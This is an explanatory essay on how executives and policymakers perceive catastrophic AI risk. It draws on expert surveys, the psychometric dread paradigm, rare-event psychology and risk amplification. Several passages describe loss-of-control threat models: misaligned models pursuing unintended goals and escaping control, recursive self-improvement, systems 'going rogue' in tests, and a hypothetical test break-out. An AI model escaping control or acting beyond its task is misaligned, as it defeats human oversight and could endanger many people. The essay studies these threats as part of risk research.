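# How Executives and Policymakers Perceive Catastrophic AI Risk

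## What it means to perceive a catastrophic risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on a vast scale, such as millions of deaths. Existential risk is the subset that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Chief executives and ministers now hear such warnings from inside the AI industry, and some take them seriously while others dismiss them. Psychologists study such differences as risk perception, which is a person's judgement of how dangerous something is, including feelings and values as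 well as estimates of probability.

People who expect a catastrophe usually describe one of two routes to it. One is misuse, in which a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to do something it could not have done alone, such as creating and spreading a disease that kills most of the world's population. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot restore it. The argument for this second route starts from misalignment, which means that a trained model may pursue goals its developers did not intend. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models how fast AI development should go, this danger rises with capability because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue such goals and better able to escape control.

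It might rise quickly if AI systems began to design better AI systems, and those designed better ones still. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that this idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that the programming and research abilities of current models now make it plausible. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Permanent loss of control differs from what journalists mean when they say that an AI system has "gone rogue". They use the phrase when a system takes some action beyond its task, which can happen in a test and be over within hours.

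Of the audiences for warnings about catastrophic AI risk, executives and policymakers have the most power to respond. The executives include the heads of companies that build AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the far larger number who run banks, hospitals and factories that use it. The policymakers are legislators, appointed officials and civil servants. The head of an AI company hears that her own product may be dangerous, while a bank's chief executive hears this about a supplier's product and can do little beyond changing how the bank uses it. A legislator can vote for rules that bind both companies but probably has to trust someone else's account of how the technology works.

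### Five answers that look like one

Pollsters and headline writers often refer to people who "believe in" an AI catastrophe. This can mean thinking a catastrophe is possible, giving it a probability, worrying about it, ranking it above other problems, or acting on it.

People who think an AI catastrophe is possible may still disagree widely about how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in ten million can both agree that AI could kill millions of people.

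A probability is more informative, but only with a stated outcome and a stated period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). At a hazard of 0.01 a month, H reaches 0.12 after a year, and the probability is about 11 percent. A 10 percent chance over five years implies a steady hazard of about 0.0018 a month, or a probability of roughly 2 percent over one year and 79 percent over 75 years. So an official who answers "2 percent" and another who answers "79 percent" may hold the same view of the danger but have different periods in mind. AI researchers exchange such estimates under the nickname p(doom), in what Axios called a "probabilistic dialect" foreign to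 most people. An official who has never thought in these terms may give a number only because a surveyor asked for one.

A person's worry does not necessarily rise or fall with their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. How highly they rank the risk, which survey researchers call salience, depends on what else they have to deal with. A minister can rank AI lower because a recession has begun, even if no one's estimate of the danger has changed. Whether people act depends on still more, including money, legal powers and what rivals will do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 AI executives were urging governments, competitors and outside bodies to impose a restraint that the executives did not think they could safely adopt alone. A person also needs some threshold at which a probability becomes a reason to act, and IST's *Safety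 Takes a Back Seat* surveyed national security practitioners about that threshold.

A hypothetical deputy head of a national digital ministry thinks an AI catastrophe is possible. When pressed for a probability, she says 5 percent by 2050, roughly the figure an adviser once gave her. She doesn't worry about it, and thinks about it only when a journalist calls. Her top priorities are, in order, a benefits system that keeps paying the wrong people, online fraud, and a shortage of engineers. AI catastrophe would not make her top ten. Yet last spring she signed the budget for a laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, because her minister had promised one. Her answers would place her among the believers in a poll on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but among the indifferent in a poll on her three most urgent problems. Someone who read only her budget would think she was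 alarmed. Her colleague refuses to name a probability and loses sleep over the subject, but does nothing because his post gives him no power over it. Believing a catastrophe is possible, estimating its probability, worrying about it, making it a priority, and acting on it are therefore not stages that people pass through in order.

AI researchers' answers to surveys about risk depend heavily on the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for predictions in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat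 of AI?*, the team's account of the survey, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the same survey 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw the two as roughly equal and 9 percent saw more risks.

The samples differ, which may account for some of the contrast between these results, but one researcher could consistently put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, have a more immediate worry about something else, and judge that the benefits are larger on the whole. A survey's framing can also influence the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the questions Grace and colleagues asked assumed there was a danger, and also reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part.

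### What the experts tell them

Few executives or officials can check for themselves whether AI poses a catastrophic risk, so they depend on experts, who give them mixed answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, is the broadest recent attempt to collect expert views. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, the experts rated risks anonymously and gave reasons, then saw what their peers had written and could revise. Anonymity lets participants learn from one another's arguments with less influence from status. The panel came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among its members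 professors, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, risk managers from large companies, and policymakers from national governments.

For each of 24 areas of risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave catastrophic harm by late 2030 an average probability of at least 10 percent in 18 of the 24 areas. They then rated the same risks assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, and the average fell in every area but stayed at or above 5 percent.

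| Area of risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a "race") | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel also rated how responsible different groups should be for dealing with the risks. It gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) median scores of 4 to 5 out of 5 across most areas. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. A minister who accepted the figures would therefore have a strong reason to act.

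It is harder to say whether she should accept them. The definition is broad, since a financial loss of $100 billion qualifies even if nobody dies, and the areas above 10 percent include environmental harm and unemployment, which few people think of when they hear "catastrophe". Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The stricter threshold must explain part of that difference, but nobody has shown how much. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which still allows one figure to be ten times the other. They concede that some biases may inflate their experts' judgements, and they present the percentages as averages of subjective belief, with 10 percent as a convenient reference level. Small changes to the definitions could move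 an area above or below that level.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates for separate areas into an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But the researchers did not ask for a joint probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some areas also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

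Even the experts on the panel ranked risks differently by severity than by concern. When all of them chose the three areas that concerned them most, only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity, though the comparison is imperfect because the experts rated severity only in areas they knew well and chose their concerns from the whole list.

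Later evidence suggests greater alarm among researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This preference does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance at 3 percent may want a slowdown because the stakes are so large, and another may want one mainly to protect people's jobs. The newsletter The Attack Surface reported that 20 of 25 researchers interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because capabilities could then improve much faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the interviews show which step in the argument worries these researchers.

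Executives can accurately cite the Delphi panel if they want to take catastrophe seriously, or the London survey if they want to dismiss it.

### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Psychology can explain a good deal about why one executive is alarmed and another is calm, but not whether a catastrophe is coming. A senator might fear AI because of a film she saw at fourteen, and a chief executive might be relaxed because his fortune is in AI shares. Rejecting either belief merely because of where it came from would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, since either person could still be right by luck.

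An explanation of this kind does have a more limited use. If the chief executive would have been calm whatever the facts were, his calm is evidence of neither safety nor danger, and other people should disregard it when they judge the risk. The University College London team claimed something similarly limited for its own results, writing that they were valuable for what they revealed about researchers' perceptions of risk, not for their "predictive power".

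A bias is a systematic departure from some standard, so calling a judgement biased requires a standard to compare it with. Psychologists can compare people's guesses about annual deaths from road accidents or lung cancer with death registers. No such register exists for AI catastrophes, and expert opinion cannot easily replace one, because the available estimates range from a fraction of a percent to more than 20 percent and use different definitions and methods. Conitzer argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. Commentators who attribute concern about AI to "doomerism", or a lack of concern to "denial", have usually already assumed how likely a catastrophe is, which is the question in dispute.

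Some errors in people's risk estimates show up even when the true risk is unknown. For example, a person who gives extinction a higher probability than the deaths of a million people has made an error. If the share of researchers who give extinction at least a 10 percent chance varies from 38 to 51 percent depending on the wording, and the wordings describe the same outcome, then something other than the danger is affecting the answers. An experimenter can test for this by changing a detail that has no bearing on the risk, such as how pleasant a product is to use, and checking whether people's estimates change. If they did, that would show that the estimates are unreliable, but not whether they are too high or too low.

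## Dread: why some hazards frighten more than their death tolls suggest

Cars kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, but many people feel less safe near a reactor than in a car. Psychologists began to study this mismatch in the 1970s, and they attribute it mainly to dread. People tend to judge a hazard as riskier when they see it as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. An AI catastrophe would have nearly all of these qualities, so the research seems to imply that leaders should find it frightening, but many of them don't.

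### How psychologists map hazards

The research began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to infer from behaviour how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing data would show what people tolerate. He concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) instead asked people directly for their judgements. Their method became known as the psychometric paradigm.

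The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged each item's risk of death and others its benefit to society. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the rest relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then decided whether the current risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be.

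Finally, they rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- whether personal skill or diligence can prevent death
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction"
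- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged participants' ratings of each hazard on each scale. Ratings on many of the scales rose and fell together. Hazards rated as highly involuntary, for example, also tended to be rated as highly uncontrollable. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such overlaps, and found two that accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the averaged ratings. After further studies with more hazards and more scales, researchers settled on the names dread risk and unknown risk. An unknown risk is one that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood. A hazard's scores on the two dimensions give it a position on a map. Paul Slovic brought this work to a wide scientific readership in *Perception of risk* (1987), arguing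 that people who regulate health and safety need to understand how others think about risk.

The table below shows how the map works. The ratings for cars and nuclear power are averages from *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the 1978 study. The ratings for AI catastrophe are invented to represent someone who takes the loss-of-control scenario seriously. Some of the original scales are reversed here so that a higher number always means more dread or less knowledge.

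| Quality (1 to 7) | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power | AI catastrophe (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6 |
| Uncontrollable | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Kills many at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Dreaded | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Average for dread risk | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Delayed | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Unknown to science | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
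| New | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Average for unknown risk | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

These simple averages are a shortcut, because a full factor analysis would weight each scale by how strongly it relates to a dimension. With dread on the horizontal axis and unknown risk on the vertical, cars are at the lower left, nuclear power is well to the right, and AI catastrophe is in the top right corner. On the maps of the 1980s, that corner contained radioactive waste and "DNA technology", which people feared mainly for what it might do in the future.

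### Dread, regulation and the experts

Dread was the most important dimension of risk perception among laypeople. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a 1980s review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that the higher a hazard's dread score, the higher its perceived risk, the more people wanted that risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted to reduce it.

The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while technical experts ranked it twentieth. The experts put motor vehicles first and X-rays seventh, while the League members put X-rays twenty-second. Slovic and colleagues found that the experts' ratings closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths. Laypeople gave roughly similar estimates when asked for annual deaths, but their ratings of "risk" also reflected other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and the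 threat to future generations. So at least part of the disagreement was about what "risk" means, and better statistics would not have settled that part.

One of the lay groups, the Active Club, somewhat resembles today's executives because its members were business and professional people. They ranked nuclear power eighth in riskiness, much lower than the League members did but much higher than the experts did. This was a single club judging a different technology some four decades ago, so it is weak evidence of how chief executives see AI, but it suggests that people in business may judge risk differently from technical experts.

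Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their replication online in August 2013 with 75 Americans, a more varied group than the Oregon participants. The ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.83 with the 1978 ranking. Two dimensions again summarised the nine scales, accounting for 84 percent of the variation. Dread's share had grown from 21 to 37 percent, and the dread dimension now more clearly included how involuntary and uncontrollable a hazard seemed.

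The link between perceived risk and wanting the risk reduced did not replicate. In 1978 the two were correlated across hazards, at 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero in this sample. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but participants on average considered their current level of risk acceptable or nearly so. They wanted cars to be five to eight times safer and nuclear power only about two and a half times safer, although they dreaded nuclear power far more. Neither study was large, and the 2013 participants were asked about acceptable risk, which isn't quite the same as regulation. Still, the older studies support a politician's expectation that dread of AI will turn into demand for strict rules better than the 2013 study does.

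In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people gave lower risk ratings to hazards that scored higher on unknown risk, and higher ratings to those that scored higher on dread. The two effects were about the same size. An AI catastrophe scores high on both dimensions, so the effects could offset each other and leave people with a fairly ordinary level of concern. However, AI is far outside the original 30 hazards, so the pattern can't be assumed to hold for it.

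### Where AI appears in newer studies

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the largest recent set of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 possible sources of risk. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities. A single dimension resembling dread dominated, and its correlation with perceived risk was 0.82. The second dimension explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth and did not match the old idea of unknown risk very well, so the ratings support the importance of dread more than they support the two-dimensional map.

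Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items, but its position among them is weak evidence of how people perceive catastrophic AI risk. Each item is only one or two words long, so participants rated "artificial intelligence" in general and could each interpret it differently. The ratings also predate the public launch of ChatGPT, since Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on 10 October 2022.

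For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about AI, including "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans". They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI to rate 15 scenarios each for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 19 among the academics and 35 among the public. The public also rated both catastrophic scenarios as more likely than the academics did.

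The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. In the academics' overall judgements of AI, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk, compared with about twice as much for the public. The academics were a convenience sample, 77 of the 119 were based in Germany, and 62 described their own knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert, so the difference is only limited evidence of the old contrast between experts and laypeople. The study did not measure dread, since participants rated risk as a whole and did not judge whether it was controllable, involuntary or fatal. Nor did it survey executives or officials as such, although Slovic and colleagues had listed legislators four decades earlier among the groups that psychometric researchers ought to survey.

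### What the averages hide

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg is among the paradigm's most persistent critics. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006), he argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty has little effect, and that researchers have measured dread badly and overstated its importance. He discounts the replications because nearly all of them used the same method and would repeat its mistakes.

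The most important of those alleged mistakes is averaging. Suppose one person rates nuclear power 7 for dread and 5 for risk, while another rates it 5 for dread and 7 for risk. The first rates bicycles 2 for dread and 1 for risk, and the second rates them 1 for dread and 2 for risk. Average dread and average risk are then both 6 for nuclear power and both 1.5 for bicycles, so dread and risk seem to match perfectly. But for each hazard, the person who feels more dread sees less risk. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the model's apparent power a "statistical illusion" produced by such averages, and estimates that the model explains only about 20 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

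Slovic and colleagues' own data show how large the difference can be. They reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople, calculating the correlations first across the 30 hazards, using averages, and then across individuals judging the same hazard.

| Correlation of perceived risk with | Across 30 hazards | Between people, average hazard | Between people, nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
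| Fatal consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Wanting the risk reduced | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common. Dread shares 46 percent of its variation with perceived risk across hazards, but only about 6 percent across people judging nuclear power. The evidence for dread is therefore weakest when the question is why people disagree about the same hazard, such as why one minister fears an AI catastrophe and another dismisses it. The paradigm is much better at explaining why people in general fear reactors more than bicycles.

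The classic model's defenders have reasonable replies. Slovic and colleagues point out that careless answers and different habits in using a scale add noise to individual ratings, and that averaging removes much of it. If everyone agrees that nuclear power is dreadful, dread cannot explain their disagreements about its risk, however strongly it affects each of them. Slovic and colleagues also cite a 1982 study by Gardner and colleagues that sought out people with different opinions. Many of the relationships found across hazards also appeared across its 367 participants, who included Sierra Club members, carwash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. *Participant-focused analysis*, a later study, also concludes that the model may be able to account for differences among people.

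The Basel results are a weaker defence than they look. The nine scales predicted 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk, but this was again variation between item averages, so Sjöberg's objection still applies. Hussain and colleagues also raised the figure to 91 percent by adding data on the words people associate with each risk, which suggests that the nine scales miss something even in the averages.

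Giving people a list of qualities to rate may also prompt concerns they would not otherwise have had. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that used open questions instead, in which nobody mentioned future generations, though people do express that concern when asked to rate it. An official might well give human extinction the highest score on such a scale without ever having worried about it.

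Other researchers sort people into types instead of averaging their responses. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) does this with a representative Pew Research Center survey of American adults, and notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others. Some of the difference between alarmed and calm executives may come from this general tendency and have little to do with AI.

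Sjöberg's remaining objection rests on his finding that experts' perception of risk has the same structure and level as the public's, except that experts judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues offers some support for the idea that expertise does not remove subjective influences. The experts' choices of the most concerning risks were scattered, with disinformation (22.1 percent) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent) close behind weapons and cyberattacks. These choices differed from the severity ratings, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been more salient, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not capture. If the second explanation is right, the experts' broader concerns would somewhat resemble those of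 the League of Women Voters.

### Do leaders judge as experts or as laypeople?

A leader who judged risk as the technical experts did would look at deaths. For cars, she could count either past deaths or expected ones and get a similar answer, because the past is a good guide to next year. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the count of past deaths is zero. But if the chance by 2030 of one that kills 800 million people is between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, the range from the forecasting tournaments, the expected toll is between 80,000 and 2.8 million. Two officials who felt no dread could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one counted past deaths and the other counted expected deaths.

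If leaders judge hazards as laypeople do, their indifference is harder to explain, but their position may reduce their dread. On the control scale, people rate how far they could avoid death through their own skill or diligence. The head of an AI company may think that her decisions have some effect on whether a catastrophe happens, and she chose to be in the business. If she rated the hazard 2 for involuntary and 3 for uncontrollable, and kept the other invented ratings from the example, her dread average would drop from 6.2 to 4.8, below nuclear power's. A bank's chief executive has no such control, so by this reasoning he should feel more dread than she does.

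Sjöberg's exception for managers leads to a similar prediction about AI executives and any minister responsible for AI. The prediction can't hold for all of them, since some heads of AI companies have publicly called for restraint. Where it holds, the person in charge may still be right, because she may know about safeguards that outsiders don't.

A more basic problem is that none of the nine scales measures whether the harm will happen. This hardly mattered in 1978, when the participants knew that reactors, cars and handguns existed. But a senator who thinks that loss of control is science fiction can still agree that it would be involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal. Even if he felt no dread and gave a 2 on that scale, the other invented ratings would put his average at 5.6, the same as for nuclear power. The map would then place loss of control among the dreaded hazards, although he doesn't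 believe it will happen. Brauner and colleagues asked about likelihood separately, and found no significant relationship between how likely the academics in their study found the AI scenarios and how risky they found them. Probably the simplest explanation of why so many leaders are unmoved is that they doubt the hazard is real, however bad it would be.

### One hazard or two

When leaders hear the word "AI", they may also be thinking of the product they know, which drafts letters and summarises reports. A company chooses to buy it, can cancel the contract, and does not expect it to kill anyone. It would score low on nearly every quality that makes up dread, whereas the catastrophe scenario would score high on nearly all of them. An executive can therefore call AI a low risk and an AI catastrophe terrible without contradiction, because the two ratings are of different things.

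Risk researchers have long split technologies into separate hazards. One of their maps from the 1980s had separate points for coal mining accidents, coal miners' diseases, uranium mining, reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) does the same for AI. Its survey measures concern about 12 named areas of risk and, separately, the perceived risk of ten concrete applications, because earlier research had found that people judge concrete cases differently from abstract descriptions.

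What a hazard reminds people of may matter as much as its separate qualities. When researchers asked people how similar various hazards were, the answers often didn't match the map. People judged nuclear power to be quite like other ways of generating electricity, perhaps because they all produce power. Other researchers speculated that its resemblance to nuclear war drove much of the public argument about reactors. By analogy, a hospital director may think of an AI catastrophe as a very bad software failure that engineers can fix quickly, while a defence official may think of it as a weapon. They could give it the same ratings on all nine scales and still react differently.

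In the usual argument for loss of control, however, the dangerous system is a more capable successor of the product the company already uses. A leader who treats the two as unrelated has to assume that the hazard will become different in kind somewhere between today's assistant and that successor, and that someone will notice when it does.

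## Familiarity: daily use, missing experience and the effect of incidents

A chief executive who has used an AI assistant daily for two years would probably call AI familiar. On the two-dimensional map of hazards, however, familiarity means the opposite of unknown risk, not frequent use. The people who rated hazards for the map did not report how often they used each technology or whether they had seen it go badly wrong. Use, understanding and experience of failure can affect perceived risk in different ways.

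### Using AI, understanding it and seeing it fail

Regular use should normally lower perceived risk, because on most days nothing bad happens. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, give driving as an example of experience that reassures people, and tornadoes and floods as examples of experience that alarms them. Using an AI assistant is more like driving. Now and then it invents a sales figure, and the executive notices and corrects it in a few seconds. She learns that AI makes mistakes that are easy to fix. But she can't apply that lesson to a loss of control, which by definition people cannot fix.

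Understanding AI could lower an engineer's concern because she knows the safeguards, or raise it because she knows what the safety tests miss. The academics surveyed by Brauner and colleagues saw less risk in AI than the public did, but most of the AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2026 wanted a slowdown or a halt. Neither survey separates knowledge of AI from enthusiasm for it. Comparing users with non-users has the same problem, since people who already like AI are likely to use it more. To find out whether use itself changes concern, researchers would have to give some people access at random or follow the same people over time.

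Living through a failure usually makes a hazard easier to remember and imagine, which raises perceived risk. Kasperson and colleagues add that the experience can also show people how far the harm extends and how well they can manage it. Executives whose bank recovers from a cyberattack over a weekend may fear the next one less. No executive or minister has lived through an AI catastrophe, so they have no such experience to draw on when judging the risk.

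### Why rare harms stay out of sight

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed how much never having seen a rare event can affect people's choices. In the experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, with its probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes, and then chose one to play for real money.

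One problem resembled a decision about paying for safety. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64 percent of the students who read the description, but only 28 percent of those who sampled. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. Each group had only 25 students per problem, so the figures for individual problems are rough, and one of the six differences was not statistically significant.

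Small samples explain much of the gap. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times in total before choosing, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In a problem with a 10 percent chance of a large prize, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize.

If a harm has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. For a harm with a 1 percent chance per trial, the chance of seeing none in 50 trials is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. If 1,000 executives each tried a product 50 times, about 605 of them would never see the harm, although it would occur about 500 times across the group. An executive would need 299 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

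A clean record is still some evidence of safety. Suppose an executive starts out thinking that the chance of harm per trial is equally likely to be 1 percent or zero. After 50 trials without harm, she should lower her confidence in the 1 percent figure from 50 percent to about 38 percent, which is far from ruling it out.

The record is even less informative about catastrophes. If the risk were constant and added up to 10 percent over five years, there would still be about a 92 percent chance of no catastrophe in the four years since the launch of ChatGPT. If the danger grows with capability, these early years were the safest and are even weaker evidence about the risk ahead. Nobody could learn from human extinction afterward, because nobody would survive it.

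Some researchers doubt that the students in these experiments were making a psychological error. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes the objection that the gap is only sampling error, since a student who never drew the 32-point loss had no reason to take it into account. The paper's subtitle, "Beyond Sample Error", suggests that Barron and Ursino think sampling error is not the full explanation. The cause matters for anyone trying to inform leaders. A fuller record of AI failures should correct leaders who neglect rare harms only because they haven't seen them, but it would help less if they also discount the failures they have seen.

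Weber (2006) used this research in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* to explain why climate change had alarmed so few people. She argues that people come to feel at risk mainly by experiencing bad consequences themselves, and less reliably from experts' statistics. Most Americans, even farmers, had not noticed serious harm from a warming climate, and the statistics described abstract, distant effects. Climate scientists, by contrast, had seen changes in the Arctic themselves and were trained to rely on models. There may be a similar divide in AI between researchers who watch models misbehave in tests and ministers who read a two-page summary.

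Weber's account seems to conflict with the Haifa experiment, in which students who read descriptions took rare events more seriously than those who sampled. But those descriptions gave an exact probability and a payoff within the hour, and warnings about climate or AI usually include neither. Weber also points out that people give recent events extra weight. A rare harm therefore tends to cause too little concern until it happens and too much just afterwards.

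### Why a small accident can cause a large reaction

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave one reason for such swings in 1973, when they described the availability heuristic. People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works well when common things are also easy to recall, but news coverage can make rare things easy to recall too. Kasperson and colleagues cite research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to the media coverage each cause received. In AI policy, Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that few members of Congress had heard of deepfakes until a faked recording of President Biden's voice reached thousands of New Hampshire voters by telephone in 2024.

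An event can also have signal value, meaning that it seems to reveal future danger, regardless of how much harm it did. A train crash that kills many people may change little outside the families affected, because people understand trains. A minor accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great concern if people conclude that the managers do not understand or control it. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radioactivity it released would probably kill nobody, but the accident was followed by stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power. Operators also shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation.

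Reacting strongly to a nearly harmless event can be rational. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI companies cannot reliably contain their own systems. She thinks a system would be 80 percent likely to break out of a test within the year if they cannot, and 20 percent likely if they can. After a break-out, she should raise her estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent, even if the break-out did no damage. An equally reasonable colleague who thought the break-out just as likely either way should not change his estimate. Reading 40 articles about the same break-out should not move the senator any further than reading one good article.

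Kasperson and colleagues combined these ideas in a framework called the social amplification of risk. Information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts, dramatic language or symbols such as the mushroom cloud can amplify the message. The message can also weaken, which the researchers call attenuation. Their examples are the public's low interest in indoor radon and in driving without seat belts. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew along the way.

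The researchers who proposed the framework deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but amplification has to be measured against something, and in practice they use technical experts' assessments. Because experts disagree so widely about AI catastrophe, the framework can help trace how a warning changes as it spreads, but it can't be used to judge whether the resulting level of alarm is warranted. The researchers called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything.

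### Spring 2026: a warning without a disaster

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 40 companies access so that they could start repairing their own systems. No disaster had happened, so officials were responding to a description of the model, much of which came from Anthropic itself.

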